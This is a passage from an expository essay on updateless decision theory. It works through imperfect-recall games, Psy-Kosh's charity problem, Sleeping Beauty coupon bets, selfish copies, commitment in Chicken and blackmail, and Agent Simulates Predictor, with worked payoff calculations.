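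When the same input can occur more than once in a single play, a self that considers a different action must decide what else would change. In the causal version of the test, it supposes that only its present action changes, while in the evidential version it supposes that it would take the new action wherever it receives that input. The evidential version is closer to UDT1, which chooses a single output for all instances that receive the input.

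A game from Tewolde and colleagues separates both tests from full optimality. The player receives a first input and chooses L, C or R, and choosing L can bring the same input again. On a second input, it chooses X or Y. The player gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for the sequence R, Y, and nothing for any other. Its expected utility is

$$5\,P(L)\,P(R)\,P(X)+P(R)\,P(Y)$$

| Policy | Expected utility | Passes the causal test | Passes the evidential test | Best policy |
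|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that starts with "C, then X" can improve by changing its rule for the first input, even though changing any single action would not help. An agent that starts with "R, then Y" can improve only by changing its rules for both inputs together. If there is only one input, the rule for it is the whole policy, so a policy that passes the evidential test is the best one.

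Lambert and colleagues defend the multiselves approach as a model of a player who can form expectations about her later choices but can control only her immediate action. They think it particularly suits organisations whose members share preferences but can't coordinate, and accept that it is less relevant where a player has more control over her plan. Copies running UDT1.1 can't communicate, but each can calculate the whole plan and knows that the others are doing the same calculation, so they have no reason to go left twice. A group of people without a shared method could well get stuck going left, even if they would all prefer to go right.

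### How hard it is to find the best policy

Dai's rule requires the agent to consider every mapping, and the number of mappings grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. With ten possible inputs and two actions for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mappings. With twenty inputs, there are more than a million. If the input is a string of ten bits, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ mappings, a number with 309 digits. A UDT1 agent compares only two outputs, no matter how many inputs are possible.

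An agent can often avoid checking the mappings one by one. If it never forgets anything, algorithms can find its best policy in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree. But the instances of a copied agent don't know what the others have seen or done, and Tewolde and colleagues show that this makes the problem much harder.

They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The result holds even if the player has only two actions for each input, never receives the same input twice in one play, and the game tree is only four levels deep. It also holds for shallower trees with a single input, if that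 input can recur. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision required.

These results cover the worst cases, and many games are easy to solve. Dai's game takes a few seconds by hand. But under a theory that requires every agent to find the best policy, agents will sometimes need a calculation that no known method can finish in reasonable time.

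Multiselves equilibria are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy that passes the evidential test if the number of actions per input is limited and the required precision is modest. For the causal test, the number of actions doesn't need to be limited. At high precision, both searches belong to classes of local search problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, although probably not as hard as finding the best policy. The advantage disappears if the agent wants a good equilibrium, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard.

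An opponent can leave a forgetful player with no stable policy. In the penalty shoot-out from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a striker picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before she kicks. She scores only if she picks the same side both times and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Scoring is worth 3 to her and failing costs her 1, and the goalkeeper's payoffs are the reverse. If he favours one side, she should always choose the other, and he should then switch. If he dives each way half the time, she averages 1 by always choosing one side, but only 0 by randomising separately at each decision. But if she always chooses one side, he should dive that way. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. A random number visible to both of the striker's selves would solve her problem, but would amount to giving her a memory.

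Tewolde and colleagues ask whether agents with limited computing power have a reason to seek causal equilibria, which take less computation to find, instead of the best policy. For copies, the answer depends partly on how they search. Suppose two copies play the left-and-right game, each making one of the two choices, and each improves a policy step by step until it passes the test. If they start from the same policy and follow the same steps, they will stop at the same policy and earn at least 1. If each starts from its own random policy, one may stop at "left, left" and the other at "right, right". Both policies are equilibria, but one copy will go left and the other right, so they will get nothing.

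## Shared and selfish goals among copies

Even agents who share a goal and start with the best plan can be led away from it by good evidence.

Yudkowsky posed a puzzle of this kind about twenty copies of one mind. Eighteen wake in green rooms if a coin lands heads, and only two if it lands tails. The rest wake in red rooms. A bet goes ahead only if everyone in a green room agrees to it, and it pays $1 for each copy in a green room and costs $3 for each copy in a red one. Before anyone wakes, the bet is worth −$20 on average. A copy that wakes in a green room thinks heads is 90% likely, so the bet seems to be worth $5.60. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong contributor, replied that the conflict doesn't depend on copying, since twenty ordinary people drawing marbles from a bucket would face it too.

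### One decider or nine

Slepnev describes a simpler version in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*. ("Anthropic" reasoning starts from evidence about one's own existence or location.) Ten people who want to help children in Africa sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". On tails, he makes nine of them deciders. Each person learns only their own status. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser then gives money to a charity.

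| | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" | Deciders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, one decider | $100 | $700 | Cannot occur |
| Tails, nine deciders | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

If the ten could plan together, they would choose "nay". A plan of saying "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and a plan of saying "nay" is worth $700. Randomising doesn't help. If every decider says "yea" with probability *p*, the average donation is

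$$350-300p+500p^9+350(1-p)^9$$

This curve bends upward everywhere, so its highest point is at one end, and the higher end is *p* = 0.

Now one of the ten learns that she is a decider. Nine people in ten learn this on tails and only one in ten on heads, so she should think tails 90% likely. Saying "yea" then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 from "nay". But every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

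Slepnev gave no credit for answering that UDT favours "nay", unless the reader could also find the mistake in the second calculation.

### Where the $910 goes wrong

The 90% figure is correct. One of Slepnev's readers imagined an outsider who opens one door, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then answers for the whole group. If she finds a decider, she should say "yea" and expect $910. If she doesn't, she should say "nay" and collect $700. She is right to act on this evidence, which is the same evidence the person in the room has.

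The $910 is also the average amount the charity gets when a particular one of the ten, Charlie, is a decider, if all deciders always say "yea". Charlie is a decider half the time. The other half of the time, heads is 90% likely, and the charity gets 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190 on average.

| Policy of all ten | Charlie is a decider | Charlie is not a decider | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
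| Say "yea" | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| Say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Charlie leaves out the middle column, which covers the occasions when he isn't a decider, because he says nothing then. But someone else answers on those occasions, following the same policy Charlie is judging. Changing that policy from "nay" to "yea" gains $210 when Charlie is a decider and loses $510 when he isn't. The outsider has no such column because she makes the decision whatever she finds behind the door.

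As in the counterfactual mugging, the cases that Charlie has ruled out still depend on the policy, because people in those cases are deciding what to say when they hear "you are a decider". An agent following UDT still says "nay" because it weights both columns by their prior probabilities.

Many readers blamed a different step. Charlie's "yea" leads to the $1,000 only if the other eight deciders also say "yea". Let *P* be the probability that they would all say "yea" if he does, and *Q* the probability that they would all say "nay" if he does. "Yea" is then worth 10 + 900*P* dollars and "nay" is worth 70 + 630*Q*. This is a serious correction for strangers, but for exact copies *P* and *Q* are both 1. The values are then the original $910 and $700, so the mistake must lie elsewhere.

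Another reader comes closer by dividing credit for the donation equally among the deciders. On tails there are nine deciders, and each would otherwise take credit for the whole donation. With shared credit, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider, and "nay" is worth $140. These figures are in the same ratio as $550 and $700. Charlie can therefore give tails extra weight for its nine deciders, as long as he also divides the credit by nine. If he doesn't divide it, he counts the $1,000 nine times. UDT needs neither step because it doesn't calculate from the position of a particular decider.

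### Strangers with the same goal

All of this assumed that the ten people follow one policy, as copies would. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev argues that they needn't be copies, or even users of UDT, if they are playing a common-interest game, in which every player assigns the same utility to every outcome. Let π\* be the combination of policies with the highest expected utility *U*. If player *i* alone switches to another policy, the result is just another combination, so

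$$U(\pi_i,\pi^{*}_{-i})\le U(\pi^{*})$$

where π\*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else. Nobody can gain by departing alone, which makes π\* a Nash equilibrium. Slepnev concludes that a player can simply follow it unilaterally. The argument covers the absent-minded driver, Psy-Kosh's problem and Dai's game with numbered copies. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because the prisoners value the same outcome differently.

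"Unilaterally" is too strong. If the other nine would say "yea", a Charlie who says "nay" as a decider can expect only 0.1 × $700 = $70, against $910 for joining them. Universal "yea" is therefore an equilibrium too, although a worse one. Slepnev's argument justifies following the best policy if the others will follow it too, but doesn't show that they will. Copies with the same input will do so automatically, but strangers need an agreement, or some evidence that the others have found the same argument and been persuaded by it.

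Ties are also a bigger problem for strangers, who have no shared list to break them. In Dai's game, two strangers may each follow a different best joint policy and get nothing. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev described the rule as following the simplest of the best equilibria, which helps only if the players agree on which is simplest.

Identical agents who can't be told apart must also all use the same probabilities. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered a group in which any member can carry out a policy alone. He showed that the best strategies for identical agents are still Nash equilibria. If such a strategy involves randomising, however, the equilibrium is weak, so a single agent could change its own probabilities without affecting the expected result.

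A puzzle from a reader of Slepnev's post shows how this can happen. Ten deciders each say "yea" or "nay", and a charity gets $1,000 for every "yea", but nothing if all ten say it. If each says "yea" with probability *p*, the charity expects 10,000(*p* − *p*¹⁰) dollars. This is highest, at $6,968, when *p* is about 0.774. The chance that the other nine all say "yea" is then exactly 0.1. One more "yea" adds $1,000 nine times in ten and loses $9,000 the tenth time, so the expected total would not change if a single decider always said "yea". If all ten did so, the charity would get nothing. If their doors were numbered, they could use the numbers to have nine people say "yea" and one say "nay", and raise $9,000.

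The common-interest argument also works only if the players' utilities match exactly. Suppose two partners each choose a quality level from 0 to 100 for a joint project, and both receive the lower of the two numbers. Whoever chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they chose the same number. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4. If both choose 100, each gets 102, but a partner who drops to 99 gets 103. Either partner can gain in the same way from any shared level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. Exact copies with the same input would both choose 100.

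### Sleeping Beauty buys a coupon

So far the money has gone to a cause, and it didn't matter which decider earned it. It can matter a great deal when each copy keeps its own money. Armstrong (2017) works through the differences in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her to sleep again. If a fair coin landed heads, the experiment ends there. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday.

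When Beauty wakes, how likely should she think it that the coin landed tails? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 2/3, because there are three possible awakenings, equally likely and impossible to tell apart, and two of them follow tails. (Their name comes from the 1/3 that they give to heads.)

Armstrong leaves this dispute aside and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to pay *x* pounds, she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. What this is worth depends on how she combines the gains of her two awakenings, which Armstrong treats as two agents:

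$$\text{Adding the gains:}\quad \tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)-\tfrac12x=1-\tfrac32x$$

$$\text{Averaging the gains:}\quad \tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12-x$$

A Beauty who adds up the copies' winnings should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder would, while one who averages them should pay up to £1/2, as a halfer would. Both calculations use only the coin's prior odds, not a probability of being awake on Monday or Tuesday. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT.

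Beauty makes the plan on Sunday and can commit her later selves to it. In the incubator version, a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms, so no earlier self can make a plan. Armstrong applies the same answers to this version by assuming that how a problem came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Someone who thinks that a promise binds only the person who made it could reject this assumption.

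The prices also show how little a bet reveals about belief. A causal thirder counts only the coupon in front of her and pays up to £2/3. An evidential halfer considers tails less likely, but takes her purchase as a sign that she buys on both days, and pays up to £2/3 as well. An evidential thirder does both:

$$\tfrac23\cdot 2(1-x)-\tfrac13x=\tfrac43-\tfrac53x$$

She pays up to 80p. At 75p she would lose an average of 12.5p per experiment, and she could have worked this out on Sunday. She is double counting, as Charlie did. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* supports such agents ("EDT" is evidential decision theory). It argues that updating rules are justified independently, as rules of belief, and that a poor fit with a decision theory is no objection to them. That may well be right about what Beauty should believe, but it gives her no reason on Sunday to let her later selves pay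 75p.

If tails created *N* copies instead of two, the adding agent would pay up to *N*/(*N* + 1) pounds. With a trillion copies that is almost the full pound, while the averaging agent would still stop at 50p. Dai had considered a case on this scale, in which one theory of physics implied about a trillion times as many runs of the agent's algorithm as another. He concluded that UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. One LessWrong contributor complained that this only hides the difficulty. He argued that a person who took part in many such experiments would observe some frequency of heads and tails, and he couldn't accept that what she should expect to see depended on her values.

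Averaging has an awkward feature of its own. Suppose Beauty averages over everybody she cares about, including Ω other people who have no part in the experiment. Her highest price is then

$$x=\frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}$$

This is £0.50 if she cares about nobody else, about £0.65 if she also cares about ten bystanders, and close to £2/3 if she cares about a large population. Armstrong compares this to a known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities can depend on which observers they put in the same class.

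### Two ways to be selfish

A selfish copy wants the money for itself, but how much it should pay depends on who counts as "itself". The two people the incubator can create are named Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They are identical except for these names, which neither can see. On heads, the incubator creates one of them, each with equal probability, and on tails it creates both.

Armstrong calls Beauty physically selfish if she cares only about the person in her own body, so what happens in a world with only Snow White doesn't matter to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist. But if only one of them exists, she cares about that person, whichever one it is, because the two are mentally the same. The table shows what each kind of Beauty gets if everyone pays *x* for the coupon.

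| World | Prior probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The physically selfish agent has exactly half the expected utility of the agent who adds, and the psychologically selfish agent has the same expected utility as the agent who averages. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to.

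These results also assume that agents who face the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities should decide alike. Armstrong admits that a causal theorist could object, since this assumes the copies' choices are linked. He suggests treating the assumption as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to keep. In the coupon bet the deal is easy to keep, because on tails both copies gain the same amount.

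For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions they might reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, each defects, expecting the other to cooperate, so the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility assuming that linking holds.

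Suppose an agent adds up its copies' gains, and each copy has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make the coupon worth an extra 5p to that copy. At any price below £2/3 (about 67p) or above about 72p, the copies can safely believe that they will all decide alike. Between those prices, this belief isn't self-confirming, because it would lead a copy that likes the colour to buy and one that doesn't to refuse. Armstrong sets aside the harder cases, in which agents that differ must also agree on how to divide their gains.

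### When one copy pays for the other

Selfish copies in Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma have different interests if each can see whether it is "1" or "2". The world program now calls *S* with two different inputs, so UDT1.1 has four policies to compare. Suppose the agent values each outcome by averaging over the two roles.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Payoffs | Average | Average if a lone defector gets 8 |
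|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the usual payoffs, the labels change nothing and both copies cooperate. If a lone defector gets more than 6 instead of the usual 5, the best policy is for one copy to defect while the other cooperates. The order of the agent's list decides which copy cooperates. If the payoff is 8 and copy 1 cooperates, copy 1 gets nothing and copy 2 gets 8. Without labels, the copies would do best at that payoff by each cooperating with probability 3/4, for an expected 3.25 each.

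If copy 1 cares about both copies' money equally, it has reason to comply, because defecting would cut their total from 8 to 2. As in any common-interest game, no player can gain by departing alone from the best joint policy. If copy 1 wants money only for itself, it has no reason to comply, because defecting would get it 1 instead of 0. Copy 2 receives a different input and defects anyway, so copy 1 can't expect its own compliance to make copy 2 treat it better.

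The remaining argument appeals to the earlier plan. If two people agree on the policy and then draw the labels from a hat, the agreement is a gamble worth 4 to each before the draw. The loser has the same reason to honour it as the agent who loses the toss in the counterfactual mugging, so anyone who would refuse to pay Omega will also refuse to honour the agreement.

But suppose a machine builds both copies at once and numbers them without a random draw. Every possible world then contains both a copy 1 and a copy 2, so the average of 4 isn't an average over possible outcomes. It could express a moral view that both copies count equally, or a copy's uncertainty about which of the two it is before it looks at its number. UDT's formula has no place for this uncertainty, because the utility function applies to whole histories, and the history contains both copies. By writing the average into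 the utility function, the modeller has given the copies a shared goal. The calculation shows what copies with that goal should do, so a selfish copy 1 can accept it and still defect.

### Values that refer to oneself

Dai calls such values indexical, meaning that their content depends on who holds them, as the meaning of "me" depends on who says it. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries.

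UDT doesn't require an agent to value all its copies equally. Dai points out that the utility function may favour some copies over others, provided that it never changes, whatever the agent observes. For example, it could count only copy 1's money. The best policy would then be to defect on "1" and cooperate on "2", and copy 2 would willingly give up its own payoff. A fixed function can't express a preference for whichever copy the agent turns out to be.

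To distinguish shared goals from selfish ones, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Outlawing anthropics* suggests imagining that each copy has a number tattooed on it and stating the utility function in terms of "the agent with number *N*" instead of "me". Two selfish copies then have two utility functions, one for each number. Although they run the same program, no single plan is best for both.

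Dai considers two ways an updateless agent might come to be selfish. Its maker could build a detailed description of the agent into its utility function, so that it cares about the individual who fits the description. Or the agent could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Dai thinks the first way doesn't fit humans, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The second isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would want to change how it decides. After seeing the coin, it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw the other side, so it refuses to pay Omega, although beforehand it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

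One reader of *Where do selfish values come from*, the post in which Dai set out these possibilities, objected that Dai was using "selfish" to mean something like "not updateless". In the more usual sense, a selfish agent cares about the welfare of a particular individual, including what would have happened to that individual in other circumstances. An agent with a fixed utility function can do this consistently, and it would pay Omega because the person who might have won the $10,000 is the same individual. The objection works less well for copies, because copy 1 has to know which individual it is before it can favour that individual, and it learns this only by reading its number.

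Dai lists indexical values among the major open problems of UDT. He writes that the theory avoids the problem by implicitly assuming that the agent has no such values, whereas humans seem to have them. He is also not satisfied with the suggestion that selfish agents should use causal decision theory, because they would have an incentive to give up both that theory and their indexical values as soon as they could modify themselves.

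Another LessWrong contributor proposed that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should follow the interests of the original. Such an agent would pay in the counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulation. The rule doesn't cover two copies that a machine builds together, since neither is the original.

Kosoy sees the conflict as a failure of rationality, not a gap in the theory. She argues that it always makes sense for an agent to commit to caring about its copies. She compares disagreeing copies to the present and future selves of someone who discounts the future inconsistently, and expects rational agents to settle such disputes by negotiating. This is good advice for someone who is about to be copied and doesn't yet know her number, but it helps copy 1 less once both copies have read theirs, because copy 2 stands to get 8 and has no selfish reason to negotiate.

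## Other agents that respond to the agent's policy

A selfish copy 1 can't influence copy 2 once both have read their numbers, but an agent can influence a complete stranger who knows its policy and chooses accordingly. Suppose she learns or predicts the policy π and then makes her best reply, the strategy with the highest expected utility for her against π. If BR(π) stands for that reply, the agent's expected utility is

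$$V(\pi,\mathrm{BR}(\pi))$$

This depends only on π, as it does with Cooper and colleagues' dependants, so the agent again faces a single-agent problem. The agent has to know what the stranger wants and how she chooses between replies that are equally good for her.

In what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, responds to it. A UDT agent can be the leader even if the follower acts first, as long as the follower has correctly predicted its policy. For example, Newcomb's predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent moves, based on her prediction of what the agent will do.

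### Committing first in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell is the UDT agent's utility and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the agent's policy is to swerve, the other driver does best by going straight, since she gets 4 instead of 3, and the agent gets 2. If its policy is to go straight, she gets 2 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so she swerves and the agent gets 4.

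The agent could also go straight with probability *p*. The other driver then expects 3 − *p* from swerving and 4 − 4*p* from going straight, so she swerves if *p* is above 1/3. With her reply filled in, the agent's expected utility is

$$V(p)=\begin{cases}2-2p & \text{if } p<1/3\\ 3+p & \text{if } p>1/3\end{cases}$$

Going straight slightly more than a third of the time is enough to make her swerve, which raises the agent's payoff from about 1.33 to about 3.33. The payoff keeps rising as the agent goes straight more often, so the best policy is "always straight", which earns 4.

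All this assumes that the other driver knows the agent's policy. Suppose she learns it with probability *k*, and otherwise expects the agent to swerve, so she goes straight. "Always straight" then earns 4*k* on average, while "always swerve" earns 2 whether or not she learns the policy. Committing to go straight is better only if *k* is above one half. The agent should swerve against a driver who goes straight no matter what.

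Demski claims that UDT agents have an advantage over agents that update, given the usual game theory assumption that players can learn one another's strategies. In games like Chicken, a UDT agent can bully updating agents or commit to ignoring bullies, and they have to respond as best they can to its policy. He describes the UDT agent as deciding "before" the others, meaning earlier in the order of reasoning but not necessarily in time. More precisely, the UDT agent wants the option of deciding first, since one available policy is to wait and see what the others do. The advantage depends on the other agent being willing to go second, and disappears if that agent is also trying to commit first.

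### Threats and subgame perfection

Going straight does the agent no harm if the other driver swerves. Carrying out a threat is harder to defend once someone has defied it. Alice warns Bob that she will track him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft raises Bob's utility by 1 and lowers Alice's by 1, and a beating lowers his by 5 and hers by another 3 because of the trouble and risk. Payoff pairs list Alice's utility first.

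| | Alice punishes theft | Alice lets it go |
|---|---|---|
| Bob steals | −4, −4 | −1, 1 |
| Bob doesn't steal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bob knows that Alice punishes theft, he doesn't steal and she loses nothing. If he knows that she doesn't punish it, he steals and she loses 1, so punishing is the better policy. But if Bob steals anyway, punishing him leaves her with −4 instead of −1, so a causal decision theorist would advise her not to punish him.

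The table has a Nash equilibrium in which Alice would punish and Bob doesn't steal. He would lose by stealing, and she can't gain by dropping a threat she never has to carry out. Standard game theory rejects this equilibrium because it isn't subgame perfect. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onwards, and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that are never reached. After a theft, only Alice has a choice to make, and punishing is worse for her than letting it go, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for Bob to steal and Alice to let it go.

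UDT drops the requirement because it never evaluates Alice's choice from inside that subgame. It weights the loss from the beating by its prior probability. Suppose Bob steals with probability ε even though he knows she will punish him, perhaps because he acts on impulse. Alice then loses 4ε on average if her policy is to punish and 1 if her policy is to let it go, so she should punish if ε is below 1/4. If Bob would steal whatever her policy was, she has no reason to threaten him.

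A milder threat might serve Alice better. If she punishes a quarter of thefts, Bob still expects to lose 0.25 by stealing, and she loses 1.75 per theft on average instead of 4. But it may take the stronger threat to deter a man who steals on impulse.

Anyone who refuses to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging will also object to Alice's policy, because after a theft she accepts a loss to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter Bob. The cases differ in practice because a causal decision theorist can also recommend the beating to protect Alice's reputation, if she expects to meet Bob again or other thieves are watching. UDT recommends the beating even if nobody will ever hear of it, provided Bob could predict it.

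### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

The same reasoning protects an agent from threats. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code has written a virus that would cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. After releasing it, she would demand $100 million to deactivate it. She is averse to risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

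A causal agent that finds the virus already released pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand if she predicts it correctly. If she misjudges the agent with probability ε and releases the virus anyway, refusing costs $150ε million on average, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying when ε is below two thirds. But if she would release the virus whatever the agent's policy was, paying would be cheaper.

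In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher predicts from the agent's original source code, which she obtained before the agent could modify itself. A version of causal decision theory that selects policies would still pay, because nothing the agent does now can causally affect the old code or what she concludes from it. If a causal agent is certain that the instance she is examining will pay, it might spend up to $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent that refuses.

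A UDT agent counts the researcher's prediction as another instance of its own decision. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that searches for proofs about each possible outcome, from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the instance in the researcher's analysis would also refuse. It therefore refuses without considering the worse outcomes.

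### When the agent can work out the prediction

The agent in that example has to derive the researcher's response from its own policy. It can fail to do so if it first works out what she has actually done, as Gary Drescher showed in 2010 with a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent and relies instead on a general understanding of how UDT agents reason. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

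The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without knowing any details of the simulation, so she leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate her and took one box would have got $1 million.

The agent's simulation is accurate, but the agent wrongly treats the prediction as independent of its choice. The predictor made that prediction by considering how the agent would choose. One reader compared the problem to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, a UDT agent takes one box even when it can see the million, because its policy for that observation helps determine whether the million is there. By analogy, the agent in Drescher's problem should treat the simulation's result as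 an observation for which it already has a policy. But to choose that policy, it needs probabilities for what the simulation will show under each policy before it runs the simulation.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that the outcome depends on what the agent can prove about the predictor. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, using the axioms of Peano arithmetic and ZFC. Peano arithmetic is a system for reasoning about whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

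| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

In both versions, the predictor fills the box if she finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

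With ZFC, the agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The box will therefore be full if the agent takes one box. The agent learns this without learning whether the box is full. It finds no proof that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

In the other version, the agent has more time but weaker axioms. It can follow the predictor's search to the end and see what she did, but it can't prove that her system is reliable. If the box were full, the agent would find a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor can prove this, so she leaves the box empty.

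One reader of the post thought the agent might be right to take both boxes here, since it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But it still troubled him that the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing and can't prove that it yields a million. Extra computation harms the agent because it gives the agent a fact about the prediction without the general rule connecting the prediction to its choice.

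### Fixing the policy early

If the problem is that the agent learns the prediction first, it could choose its policy before it has thought long enough to learn the prediction. Demski (2017) develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to choose an action based on the improved probabilities.

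In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has to choose its policy before it knows what the predictor will do, and early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice and respond to it. If the predictor puts money in the opaque box in proportion to her confidence that the agent will take only that box, the agent's best policy is to always do so. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% confident of this, the agent can take both boxes 5% of the time and average $1,000,050.

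Demski applies the same method to an agent whose creator wants somebody to plant flowers. The agent has other goals and would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The creator examines its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant the flowers. An agent that starts from the fact that it exists will see no reason to plant them, so the creator won't run it. To avoid this, the agent has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists, which is impossible if its axioms already include that fact.

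Demski gives no principled answer to how early the agent should choose its policy, and calls his method "a dirty trick". If the agent chooses too soon, its beliefs are almost random and it may adopt an absurd policy, but if it waits too long, it already knows the fact it should have ignored. A reader suggested using an even briefer run of the inductor to decide how long the brief run should be, but the agent would then need a way to set the length of the even briefer run. *Predictable Exploration* recommends choosing at the earliest stage where the agent can do so sensibly, but says it isn't clear what "sensibly" means.

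In the Troll Bridge problem, no choice of timing seems to help. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses merely as an experiment. Demski sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that an agent using his method will eventually conclude that crossing is a bad idea, even if it began with good beliefs.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes another approach that solves Agent Simulates Predictor. Its agent considers many models of how its choice enters a problem and chooses optimistically among them. It can therefore keep pressing a button that shocks it, because there is always another model in which the next press has a good result.

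### A human who writes nine

Slepnev described a game in 2011 in which the weaker party doesn't need any proofs. Soares and Fallenstein present it as a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate him. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars he or it wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

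The human knows little about UDT but has heard that it is very good at prediction. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1. So he writes 9, and the agent, having simulated him, writes 1.

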